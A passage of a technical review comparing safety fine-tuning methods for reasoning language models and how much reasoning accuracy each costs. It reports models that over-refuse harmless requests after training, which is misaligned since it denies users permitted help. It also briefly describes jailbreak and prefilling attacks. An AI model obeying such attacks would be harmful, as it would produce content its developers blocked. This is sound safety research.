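The experiment is weak support, partly because the chat model is far smaller than the three reasoning models and the experiment doesn't measure the intrinsic dimension of either skill. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also trained chat models with LoRA, at 7 and 8 billion parameters, and got good results. They used 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses, and added 12,000 general instructions from the OpenOrca collection for one version of full fine-tuning.

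| Model | Training | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MMLU | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 71.2 | 80.9 | 70.4 | 40.1 |
| | Full, safety data | 60.4 | 79.7 | 67.2 | 0.1 |
| | Full, mixed data | 61.4 | 79.9 | 68.8 | 16.3 |
| | LoRA, safety data | 70.2 | 81.2 | 69.5 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 45.8 | 68.6 | 54.5 | 18.3 |
| | Full, safety data | 32.6 | 66.3 | 9.3 | 0.1 |
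| | Full, mixed data | 42.0 | 64.6 | 63.4 | 15.3 |
| | LoRA, safety data | 45.6 | 68.4 | 53.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 10.0 | 40.2 | 56.8 | 56.7 |
| | Full, safety data | 0.4 | 39.0 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| | Full, mixed data | 14.4 | 39.9 | 55.5 | 29.4 |
| | LoRA, safety data | 12.6 | 40.2 | 53.4 | 7.2 |

Qwen2.5-7B solved 54 fewer MATH-500 problems after full fine-tuning on safety data and five fewer after LoRA, the latter well within the noise. The model doesn't write long reasoning traces, so the result doesn't directly concern the safety tax. But it conflicts with the idea that LoRA fails on chat models because following instructions is a low-dimensional skill. Model size or the safety data could explain the difference.

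Refusals explain part of the damage here too. Random guessing would score about 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with four options per question, but two of the fully fine-tuned models scored below 10%. Mou and colleagues read the responses and found that these models often refused harmless instructions.

They argue that LoRA succeeds because its corrections are nearly orthogonal to the directions the original weights mainly use, so the two interfere little. They found that this holds more strongly for safety training than for training on code or finance. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also found that LoRA updates overlapped less with the original weights than full fine-tuning updates did in most parts of R1-14B, though the difference was sometimes small.

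They then deliberately reduced the overlap. Penalizing it during training gave about the same results however strong they made the penalty. They also tried removing the parts of the finished correction that overlapped with the 64 strongest directions of each original matrix, then scaling up the rest to recover the lost safety. This improved results on AIME and GPQA, and slightly on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with stricter tests, but slightly worsened them on the similar HumanEval+. If overlap were the main cause of the remaining loss, removing it should have helped more consistently.

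### Whether LoRA simply learns less

LoRA might preserve reasoning only because it teaches the model less about safety. Results from Mou and colleagues partly support this. After LoRA, 7.8% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B, compared with almost none after full fine-tuning on the same data. The gap was larger with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer a safe response over a harmful one. When Mistral-7B was trained with DPO, 40.0% of the attacks succeeded after LoRA and 0.1% after full fine-tuning.

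But less learning can't be the whole explanation. For both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA gave better safety and mathematics scores than full fine-tuning on the mixed data. It also brought R1-7B, R1-8B and R1-14B close to the safety of the fully fine-tuned models on plain harmful requests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman left out jailbreak tests as beyond the scope of safety fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether LoRA's safety would hold up as well against jailbreaks.

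The most worrying result comes from *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights to 4 bits, on the original DirectRefusal data and on a version that s1.1-7B had rewritten in its own words. The reasoning score is the average over GPQA, MATH-500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro.

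| Training of s1.1-7B | Reasoning | Safe responses, three tests | Harmful answers, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 38.3 | 55.1 |
| Full, original data | 18.5 | 99.5 | 1.2 |
| QLoRA, original data | 58.0 | 38.3 | 56.8 |
| Full, rewritten data | 48.7 | 96.3 | 1.9 |
| QLoRA, rewritten data | 59.2 | 98.7 | 4.7 |

With the original data, QLoRA preserved reasoning but left the model as unsafe as before. The rank was 16, so the failure can't be due to too few update directions. The learning rate of 1e-5 was a fifth of the rate for full fine-tuning, but the same rate worked with the rewritten data. Earlier work by In and colleagues had also made DeepSeek models much safer with similar settings.

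Five of the eight scores match the untrained model's to one decimal place, including all three safe-response rates and the score on MMLU-Pro, by far the largest test. That would be surprising even if the training had taught the model nothing, because compressing the weights usually changes some answers. A fault in the training run or the evaluation seems at least as likely as a real failure of LoRA, and a second run would help determine which it was.

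The evidence for LoRA is stronger with the rewritten data. With the same examples, the QLoRA model was slightly safer than the fully fine-tuned one on the three tests and scored 10.5 points higher on reasoning. This is also the only comparison of the two methods on a model from the s1.1 family, which loses reasoning ability easily. But the two models were trained with different learning rates, which could account for much of the gap, so Xie and colleagues don't show how much of it is due to LoRA.

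### Protecting particular weights

LoRA limits how many directions a change can use, but even a rank-1 correction can alter nearly every entry of a matrix, including entries that matter for reasoning. RPSA (reasoning-preserved safety alignment), another method from 2025, protects individual weights. As Xie and colleagues describe it, RPSA freezes the weights that are critical for reasoning during safety fine-tuning and finds them with the diagonal of the Fisher information. For a weight θᵢ, this is

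Fᵢ = average of ( ∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θᵢ )²

It measures how strongly the probability of a response y to a prompt x reacts to a small change in that weight. If safety fine-tuning changes each weight by a small amount δᵢ, the KL divergence between the old and new models' responses is roughly

½ Σ Fᵢ δᵢ²

Changing a weight by 0.01 adds 0.005 to the divergence if Fᵢ is 100, but only 0.00005 if it is 1. Freezing the weight with Fᵢ = 100 and training the one with Fᵢ = 1 should therefore disturb reasoning less. The approximation fails for large changes, and the diagonal ignores interactions between weights, so two changes that are harmless separately could still do damage together. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach, restricting the direction of each update during reinforcement learning.

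### A more general theory

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, study the opposite order of training, in which a developer takes a safe model and fine-tunes it for a new capability. One of their theorems covers training that keeps the weights within a distance ε of their starting point:

old-task gap after training ≤ old-task gap before + L × ε

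The gap is the model's loss on a task minus the lowest possible loss, and L is the steepest rate at which the old task's loss can rise near the starting weights. The paper treats safety as the old task, but the proof doesn't depend on that, so the bound also holds when reasoning is the old task and safety is the new one. The bound may explain why low learning rates and few epochs protect reasoning, since both keep ε small. The s1.1 models may be fragile because L is large for them, though nobody has measured it. The theorem doesn't apply specifically to LoRA, because LoRA limits the rank of a change, not its size.

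A second theorem concerns training on both kinds of data at once, where the model minimises its capability loss plus λ times its safety loss:

capability gap ≤ λ Σ q(x) KL( safe responses to x ‖ capability responses to x )

The sum runs over prompts x that can occur in both datasets, and q(x) is the share of the safety data with prompt x. If λ is 0.5, the divergence on each shared prompt is 5, and shared prompts make up 2% of the safety data, then the gap is at most 0.05. If no prompt occurs in both datasets, the bound is zero. Harmful requests and mathematics problems are different prompts, so, despite the paper's title, the theorem doesn't imply that a safety tax is unavoidable.

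This result assumes that the model is flexible enough to fit both datasets and that training finds the best solution. It also treats each prompt separately, whereas real models generalise from one prompt to another, which is how refusals can spread to mathematics.

Chen and colleagues tested their theory on Llama-2-7B, but their "safety" data was Orca, a collection of general instructions that includes summaries and reasoning tasks. The tests therefore show how training on one kind of instruction data erodes what a model learned from another, not how safety training affects reasoning. When they trained the model on a second dataset while penalising its loss on Orca, code gave the best results, which they attribute to its small overlap with Orca's prompts. Keeping the weights close to their starting values preserved the old task well, but the model learned the new task less well than it did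 with the loss penalty. If safety were the new task and reasoning the old one, a tight limit on the update would protect reasoning but could leave the model less safe.

Experiments in this opposite order show a similar trade-off, though not in every model. SafeLoRA restricts LoRA updates to directions associated with safety while a model learns a new skill. In tests on four datasets, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that SafeLoRA made Llama models safer but consistently worse at the new skill. Results for Qwen models were less consistent, and on one science dataset SafeLoRA made an 8-billion-parameter model both less accurate and markedly less safe.

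## Experiments that change who writes the safety examples

Most of the safety examples in the experiments so far came from DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, or a researcher who put the same sentence before every refusal, rather than from the target model. Two papers from 2026 test whether using examples from an outside source causes the loss of accuracy. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie and colleagues had the target model rewrite existing examples in its own words (DGR). Lee and colleagues had the target model write its own refusals from scratch (ThinkSafe).

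### Why the writer could matter

SFT pushes up the score of each token in an example response with a strength proportional to 1 − q, where q is the probability the model already gives that token. A token with a probability of 0.02 gets a push about 20 times as strong as one with a probability of 0.95 (0.98 versus 0.05). Unfamiliar text therefore changes the weights much more than text the model would have written anyway, and much of that change may concern style rather than safety. Xie and colleagues conjecture that this mismatch between the examples and the model's own writing is the main cause of the safety tax.

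Research on forgetting in general gives the idea some support. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning and found that a model forgets more of its old skills when its responses to the new task move further from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) varied who wrote the training answers. They trained chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on one task and measured forgetting, the drop in performance on other tasks. When the task was following instructions, correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model caused more forgetting than correct answers from the original model. But for a similar gain on the new task, training on the model's own answers still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did. If safety training works the same way, examples the model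 writes itself should reduce the loss of reasoning ability without always removing it.

### Rewriting existing examples

DGR adapts a method from *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024), in which a chat model rewrites the reference answers in a dataset before training on them. In the 2024 method, the rewriting prompt includes both the instruction and the reference answer. In DGR, the target model rewrites the trace and the answer separately, and the prompt contains only the text to be rewritten.

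The model sometimes keeps reasoning without ever finishing a rewrite, or comments on the rewriting task instead of performing it. Xie and colleagues reject any output that exceeds 5,000 tokens or contains a phrase from a list that includes "rephrase" and "in other words", and keep the original text in the dataset instead.

Rewriting can change an example very little. In one DirectRefusal example, the trace "I should not answer this question!" became "For safety, I must not answer this question." The next table shows the effect of rewriting on s1.1-7B, with the same harsh full fine-tuning in every run. The reasoning score is the average over GPQA, MATH-500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro.

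| Training data | Reasoning | MATH-500 | Safe responses, three tests | Harmful answers, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 81.4 | 38.3 | 55.1 |
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5 | 10.2 | 99.5 | 1.2 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7 | 65.6 | 96.3 | 1.9 |
| STAR-1, original | 40.7 | 54.3 | 98.4 | 17.1 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1 | 64.4 | 98.1 | 4.8 |
| R1-ACT, original | 21.1 | 20.0 | 98.4 | 40.0 |
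| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3 | 59.0 | 98.4 | 39.9 |

The gains with DirectRefusal and R1-ACT are far too large to be noise, and they came with little or no loss of safety. But the model remained 9 to 16 points below its starting score with all three rewritten datasets, so rewriting reduced the loss in reasoning ability but did not eliminate it. The exact figures are also uncertain. With "This is" changed to "Below is" in the rewriting prompt for DirectRefusal answers, the MATH-500 score was 58.2% instead of 65.6%.

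STAR-1 gained only 3.4 points, and its MMLU-Pro score fell from 11.0% to 7.6%, probably because many answers were missing. One published rewrite suggests a possible reason for the small gain. The target model wrote it, but it doesn't look much like the traces the model writes when it reasons. The original trace, about a request to break into a gun safe, begins "Okay, so the user is asking" and contains a "Hmm". The rewritten trace is a set of notes under the headings "Safety Decision" and "Response Plan", which echo the wording of the rewriting prompt.

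The method also helped a larger model, s1.1-32B, which averaged 68.4% before safety fine-tuning, 47.0% after training on the original DirectRefusal examples and 60.1% after training on the rewritten ones. (AIME replaced MMLU-Pro in this average.) With the original examples, the model lost 36 points on GSM8K but only 18 on the harder MATH-500, so refusals or unreadable answers probably explain part of the loss. Rewriting the examples raised the GSM8K score from 58.1% to 88.3%. It also made the model somewhat less safe against disguised requests, lowering the share of safe responses on WildJailbreak from 91.6% to 82.0%.

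### Correlation with similarity

To test the conjecture, Xie and colleagues took 600 DirectRefusal examples and raised the share of rewritten ones from 0 to 100%. The accuracy of s1.1-7B rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. They also measured how similar each trained model's MATH-500 responses were to the original model's in wording and meaning. Most of these similarity scores rose with accuracy, and the researchers concluded that the shift away from the model's original distribution is a primary cause of the lost reasoning ability.

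The researchers set the share of rewritten examples themselves, so the experiment shows that rewriting helps, but not that similarity is the reason. Because they measured similarity after training, on mathematics problems, low similarity may be another sign of the damage rather than its cause. A model that refuses a problem gets it wrong and also writes something very unlike the original model's solution, so refusals would lower both accuracy and similarity, whatever caused them.

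Rewriting could also help by making the examples more varied. The original DirectRefusal traces repeat one sentence a thousand times, and a model can learn to produce that sentence regardless of the prompt. Varied rewrites may weaken this habit, no matter who writes them. As a control, a different model could rewrite the same examples with the same prompts. If its versions protected reasoning equally well, the benefit would come from paraphrasing and not from the target model's own style.

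### Refusals written by the target model

ThinkSafe uses SafeChain's prompts but discards the responses. The target model answers the harmless prompts as usual. Before each harmful prompt, Lee and colleagues insert an instruction: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The model writes a trace and a refusal, and Llama Guard removes any response it classifies as unsafe. The team then trains the model on the remaining responses with LoRA for three epochs. The training examples leave out the inserted instruction, so the model learns to refuse without it.

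The instruction is necessary. For comparison, the team sampled five responses to each prompt without it and kept the prompt only if all five were safe, as Jiang and colleagues had done for SafeChain. A prompt that the model answers safely with probability α then survives with probability α⁵, which is 59% when α is 90% but only 0.2% when α is 30%. The dataset therefore contains few of the prompts on which the model needs to improve. Qwen3-8B's safety score (lower is better) was 19.6% before training, 21.3% after training on this dataset and 4.5% after ThinkSafe.

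The exact wording matters less than how direct the instruction is. Placing the instruction after the prompt worked about as well for Qwen3-0.6B, but asking the model to evaluate risks or examine the user's intent gave worse safety. Average reasoning accuracy stayed about the same across all four wordings.

### The nearest safe distribution

Lee and colleagues give a mathematical argument for self-written examples. For one prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives response y. Let S be the set of responses that the safety filter accepts, and let α be their total probability under p. Deleting the rejected responses and rescaling the rest gives the filtered distribution:

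p⁺(y) = p(y) / α for y in S, and 0 otherwise

Now take any distribution r that contains only accepted responses, such as a teacher model's refusals. Within S, p(y) equals α p⁺(y), so

KL(r‖p) = Σ r(y) log( r(y) / (α p⁺(y)) ) = −log α + KL(r‖p⁺)

The term −log α is the same for every r. The other term, KL(r‖p⁺), is never negative and is zero only when r equals p⁺. The filtered original distribution p⁺ is therefore the safe distribution closest to the original model, and any other safe distribution r is farther away by KL(r‖p⁺).

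Suppose a model has only three possible responses to a harmful prompt. The next table compares the filtered distribution with the refusals of a teacher that tends to give one-line answers, and with the model's own refusals when it is given an added instruction.

| | Original model | Filtered original | Teacher | Instructed model | Instructed, then filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with reasons | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
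| One-line refusal | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Harmful answer | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 1.61 | 2.56 | – | 1.63 |

The original model refuses 20% of the time, so the smallest possible divergence is −log 0.2 = 1.61. The teacher is as safe as the filtered model, but its divergence is 0.95 above this minimum because it often writes a kind of refusal that the original model rarely writes.

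ThinkSafe uses the instruction because sampling from the filtered distribution is slow when the model rarely refuses. The instruction slightly changes the mix of refusals. In the example, it multiplies the probability of a refusal with reasons by 4 and the probability of a one-line refusal by 6. Let V be the variance of this multiplying factor, weighted by p⁺, divided by the square of its mean. The excess divergence is at most log(1 + V). In the example, V is 0.037, so the bound is 0.036. The actual excess is 0.017.

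Whether self-writing beats a teacher overall also depends on the harmless prompts, where the self-written responses have no excess at all. Let λ be the share of harmful prompts, and let G be the teacher's average excess on each kind of prompt. Self-written data has the lower average divergence if

(1 − λ) G(harmless) + λ G(harmful) > λ × average of log(1 + V)

The instruction may distort the model's refusals, as long as the distortion is smaller than the difference between the teacher's text and the model's own. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because log(1 + V) is only an upper bound on the distortion.

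Perplexity is an indirect check on how well the examples match the target model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is lower when the text is more predictable to the target model. For Qwen3-1.7B, the ThinkSafe examples have a perplexity of 1.55 and the STAR-1 examples 7.35, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 65% and 14%. Perplexity doesn't measure mismatch alone, because it also falls when text is repetitive. ThinkSafe also sampled its responses at a temperature of 0.6, which favours probable tokens.

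A small divergence on the training prompts doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its mathematics. Lee and colleagues prove that the average score on harmless prompts can change by at most

(share of responses filtered out) + √(δ/2)

where δ is the average divergence that remains between the training target and the trained model. For Qwen3-8B, Llama Guard removed 0.74% of the harmless responses. Even with a δ of only 0.02, the bound would allow a change of 10.7 percentage points, more than most of the losses in dispute. It also covers only harmless prompts like those in the training data, which are general requests and not competition problems.

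### ThinkSafe's results

The next table shows each model's results before and after ThinkSafe. The reasoning score is the average over AIME 2024, GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA, with eight answers per question. The harmful-answer rate is the average over HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak.

| Model | Reasoning | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.0 → 44.0 | 62.6 → 37.4 | 5.2 → 6.4 |
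| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.9 → 64.4 | 46.6 → 22.5 | 1.2 → 2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5 → 77.2 | 29.8 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.1 → 78.4 | 26.0 → 5.6 | 0.4 → 1.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.6 → 82.1 | 22.7 → 3.3 | 1.6 → 2.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7 → 82.9 | 25.8 → 6.0 | 1.6 → 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 53.8 → 57.3 | 67.0 → 55.9 | 0.0 → 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 69.2 → 69.6 | 57.9 → 39.2 | 1.2 → 0.4 |
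| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 67.7 → 67.6 | 52.0 → 24.9 | 0.4 → 1.6 |

No model lost more than a point of reasoning accuracy, over-refusal stayed low, and the larger Qwen3 models became much safer. The apparent gains in reasoning are less convincing. The 1.5B model's gain comes mostly from AIME, where it solved 3.5 more problems on average. Qwen3-8B's gain comes mostly from GPQA, but every other training method in the paper also raised its GPQA score by at least 7 points, so the score before training may be too low.

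SafeChain is the best baseline for judging how the writer of the safety examples affects reasoning, because it uses the same pool of prompts as ThinkSafe. Across the seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, reasoning accuracy was on average 2.6 points higher after ThinkSafe than after SafeChain, and higher on six of them. Nearly two thirds of that gap comes from AIME's 30 problems. The exception was Qwen3-8B, which scored 78.7% after SafeChain and 78.4% after ThinkSafe. Training on another model's text therefore doesn't always harm reasoning, at least with LoRA.

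### Swapping the writers

Lee and colleagues ran a more direct test that kept the ThinkSafe procedure and changed only which model wrote the safety examples. They had Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B each write a dataset, then trained each model on the other's. Both became worse at reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points, compared with half a point when trained on its own dataset.

Learning from a weaker reasoner can't fully explain Qwen3-1.7B's loss of accuracy. Its score fell 22.6 points from 64.9% to about 42%, well below the 53.8% of its teacher, the DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek model also lost accuracy, even though its teacher was stronger. The same thing happened in a second swap, between Qwen3-8B and the 7B DeepSeek model.

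This is the strongest evidence for the mismatch hypothesis, since the two datasets in each swap had the same prompts, instruction and filter. Formatting remains one alternative explanation. The DeepSeek models leave out the marker that opens a reasoning trace, whereas Qwen3 models write it. If the swapped data kept this difference, Qwen3-1.7B may have learned a format that interfered with its reasoning or with how its answers were scored. A swap between two models with identical formats would test this explanation.

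Training on another model's examples improved safety more in one case. The DeepSeek 1.5B model's safety score improved by 14.3 points with Qwen3's responses, compared with 8.0 points with its own. A developer might accept some loss of reasoning ability for that extra safety.

Other properties of a teacher probably matter besides its similarity to the student. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that weaker teachers do more damage. The chat model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct lost 48% to 57% of its general utility after safety training on traces from the 1.5B DeepSeek model. In another setting, *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) found that leaving self-written responses out of a teacher's training data reduced general reasoning ability.

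### What the model has to know already

ThinkSafe works only if the target model can write a proper refusal when told to. Lee and colleagues expect models with earlier safety training to be able to do this, but not base models without it. Nearly every model in their experiments could. Llama Guard rejected 0.16% of Qwen3-8B's responses to harmful prompts, but 12.9% of the 1.5B DeepSeek model's.

Models generate refusals less reliably when a developer wants them on a subject the model doesn't treat as harmful. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) used the ThinkSafe recipe to teach Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. They accepted a response only if the WildGuard filter classified it as a refusal, which is a stricter condition than being safe. With one attempt per prompt, 19.88% of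 the harmful prompts produced no acceptable refusal. Repeated attempts with increasingly forceful instructions reduced that share to 0.20%. ThinkSafe discards the failed prompts, which may remove the ones on which the model most needs training.

Training a model only on refusals it wrote itself doesn't prevent over-refusal. Qwen3-8B refused 74% of the harmless XSTest prompts after such training, up from 2%. In a separate comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues replaced SafeChain's answers to harmless prompts with the target model's own, and over-refusal fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. This supports the mismatch hypothesis for over-refusal, but doesn't show whether it holds for mathematics.

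The 1.5B DeepSeek model had a different problem. Llama Guard accepted 87% of its responses to harmful prompts, but after training it still answered 74% of StrongREJECT requests harmfully, down from 82%. When Lee and colleagues trained it on STAR-1, also using LoRA, the rate fell only to 77%. Wang, Tu and colleagues had made the same model much safer with full fine-tuning on STAR-1, though they used different tests. The mild LoRA training may therefore have limited the safety gain more than a lack of knowledge did. LoRA may also have kept the reasoning losses small for every dataset in the paper. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that full fine-tuning could give different results.

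### How self-written text can damage reasoning

A model's own text can still be bad training data if the model had help writing it. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with mathematics in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* Self-distillation means training a model to imitate itself, usually as it behaves when its prompt contains extra information. R1-7B wrote two sets of 800 correct solutions, one without help and one with a full correct solution in the prompt. The researchers then trained a copy of the model on each set.

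| Training of R1-7B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Own solutions, written without help | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Own solutions, written with the solution in the prompt | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Every training solution was correct and came from the target model, yet training on the solutions written with help cut the AIME 2024 score by more than half, while training on the others did little harm. The solutions written with help averaged about 2,000 tokens, compared with 12,000 for the others, and contained few expressions of doubt. In a related measurement on 100 problems, Kim and colleagues counted how often responses used ten words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". The average was 182.5 uses per response without help and 8.8 with the full solution in the prompt. A model doesn't need to question its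 steps when it already has the answer, but if it learns to write with the same confidence on new problems, it may not notice its mistakes.

Length and doubt changed together, so the table alone can't separate their effects. Kim and colleagues therefore ran GRPO on mathematics problems and penalised the ten words, even in correct solutions. Accuracy fell, but less than with self-distillation. This is evidence that suppressing doubt causes some of the loss in accuracy, although the penalty also shortened the responses. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), an earlier paper by mostly the same team, reports similar losses after training two models on 800 of their own traces without expressions of doubt. On AIME, one model went from solving 4 problems to 2 and the other from 5 to 1, but these numbers are too small to show much on their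 own.

These results make the mismatch hypothesis more precise. The important factor should be how probable a response is when the model sees only the user's prompt, as it will after training. Knowing which model wrote the response gives only a rough estimate of that probability.

ThinkSafe runs some of this risk, because the model reads in the inserted instruction that a prompt is harmful before it has thought about it. The refusal traces may therefore contain less deliberation than the model needs to judge a request without that instruction. But the model writes the harmless examples without the instruction, like the set that did little damage in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, which may be one reason why ThinkSafe loses so little reasoning accuracy. DGR seems more exposed, since the model rewrites a finished trace and already has its conclusion. In a harmless R1-ACT example, the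 original trace includes "I'm not entirely sure where to start", and the rewritten one lists the main considerations without hesitation. Nobody has tested whether this explains the 9 to 16 points that the DGR models still lost.

Training the model on-policy wouldn't remove the problem by itself. Kim and colleagues also had R1-7B write solutions without help during training, and trained it to match the probabilities from a copy that had the full solution in its prompt. The model's AIME 2024 score fell by about 40%, whereas GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. The score fell less when the copy's prompt contained only the final write-up, without the reasoning trace.

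Self-written examples also go out of date as training changes the model. DGR and ThinkSafe both create their data once, from the original model. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that writing new examples at the start of each epoch substantially reduced forgetting. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) counts fixed self-written traces among the causes of the safety tax and replaces them with responses the model writes during training.

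## Experiments with on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning

Research on forgetting suggests that on-policy training preserves old skills better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so safety researchers have tried two on-policy methods. In distillation, a teacher corrects each token of the model's response, and in reinforcement learning, a grader scores the whole response.

### A teacher with a hidden instruction

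*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* introduces OPSA, a method in which the teacher is a frozen copy of the target model with an extra instruction in its prompt. The model in training (the student) never sees this instruction. For a harmful prompt, the instruction allows only a refusal. For a harmless one, it tells the teacher to respond helpfully and directly.

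The student writes a response y to the plain prompt q. At each token t, training pulls the student's probabilities for the next token toward the teacher's probabilities at the same point in the same response:

L = average over q and y of Σₜ KL( teacher(· | c, q, y before t) ‖ student(· | q, y before t) )

Here c is the hidden instruction. The main experiments use an equal mix of this divergence and the reverse one, KL(student‖teacher).

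Suppose the student would begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" 60% of the time and with "I", as in "I can't help", 40% of the time. If the teacher's probabilities are 5% and 95%, the divergence at that token is 0.70. Where the two models assign the same probabilities, the divergence is zero and the token doesn't change the student. SFT makes every token of the example more probable, whether or not the models agree.

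To see where teacher and student disagree, the researchers compared them on 500 responses that Qwen3-0.6B wrote to harmful prompts. The divergence peaked in the first 10 tokens and had faded by about the 30th. It was especially large at words that start a compliant answer, such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and at formatting marks that start a structured one. SafeKey had similarly found that an early sentence tends to decide whether a response is safe.

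ThinkSafe, which trains a model on refusals it wrote beforehand, left more of this divergence than OPSA did. The paper takes this to be why SFT on self-written text still reduces reasoning ability somewhat. But OPSA trains the student to match this teacher, so its lower divergence is unsurprising.

### Choosing the instruction

The teacher can correct the student only if the instruction changes the teacher's behavior. The team had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidate instructions and measured each one's teacher flip rate, the share of harmful requests that the untrained model answers harmfully without the instruction and safely with it. They then trained three models with a mild, a firm and a strict instruction, using only 96 harmful prompts. WildBenign is a set of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. All figures are percentages.

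| Model | Instruction | Flip rate | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Refusals, WildBenign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Mild | 11 | 73 | 0.3 |
| | Firm | 71 | 11 | 24.8 |
| | Strict | 78 | 5 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mild | 19 | 42 | 0.0 |
| | Firm | 58 | 16 | 8.8 |
| | Strict | 66 | 9 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | Mild | 9 | 76 | 4.1 |
| | Firm | 35 | 40 | 16.6 |
| | Strict | 54 | 35 | 16.5 |

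The flip rate predicted the order of the harmful-answer rates in all three models, so it seems a useful, low-compute way to choose an instruction. In the paper's own figures, WildBenign refusals rose from nearly zero to 19% or more in both Qwen3 models, which contradicts its claim that over-refusal did not rise with the flip rate.

### OPSA against ThinkSafe

For the main comparison, the team trained five models with each method on SafeChain's 40,000 prompts, using full fine-tuning for three epochs at a learning rate of 1e-5. The reasoning score averages GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA, HumanEval and MBPP. The safety score is 100 minus the average of three harmful-answer rates and two over-refusal rates.

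| Model | Reasoning before | ThinkSafe | OPSA | Safety before | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 | 44.3 | 48.0 | 59.8 | 82.7 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 | 67.8 | 72.0 | 70.4 | 89.9 | 92.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 83.3 | 86.6 | 83.3 | 96.1 | 96.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.2 | 57.6 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 73.0 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 67.0 | 90.8 | 93.1 |

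OPSA beat ThinkSafe on both scores in every model, by an average of 4.00 points in safety and 3.04 in reasoning. More than half of the reasoning advantage comes from HumanEval, where the average gap was 8.7 points. Qwen3-8B also scored 10 points higher on HumanEval than it had before safety training. The team used the SafeChain paper's coding procedure, which had produced similar jumps on HumanEval, so these gains may be weak evidence of better reasoning.

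Mathematics scores on GSM8K and MATH-500 fell after OPSA in all five models. Qwen3-0.6B had the largest fall, from 75.7% to 64.1% on MATH-500 and from 79.1% to 72.0% on GSM8K. The other four models lost between 0.6 and 3.9 points on MATH-500. Across the mathematics and science benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA), the average loss was 2.1 points with OPSA, about half the 4.4 points lost with ThinkSafe.

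The instruction for harmless prompts may have contributed to the loss. With it, the student learns to imitate a copy of itself that has been told to answer directly, and Kim and colleagues had shown that imitating a more confident copy can make a model worse at mathematics. Training without the instruction would test this. The mathematics tests also cut off responses at 4,096 tokens, so a change in trace length could have raised or lowered the scores.

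OPSA's safety gains held up well against prefilling attacks, which force a response to begin with compliant words. None of these attacks succeeded against Qwen3-1.7B or Qwen3-8B after training. But the PAIR attack succeeded more often against OPSA than against ThinkSafe in three of the five models. OPSA also made the models refuse 8% to 21% of WildBenign prompts, up from 0.5% or less.

### Is it the on-policy training that helps?

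OPSA differs from ThinkSafe in two ways. The student learns from its own current responses, and it learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities instead of a single example token. We can't tell from the comparison above which difference protects reasoning.

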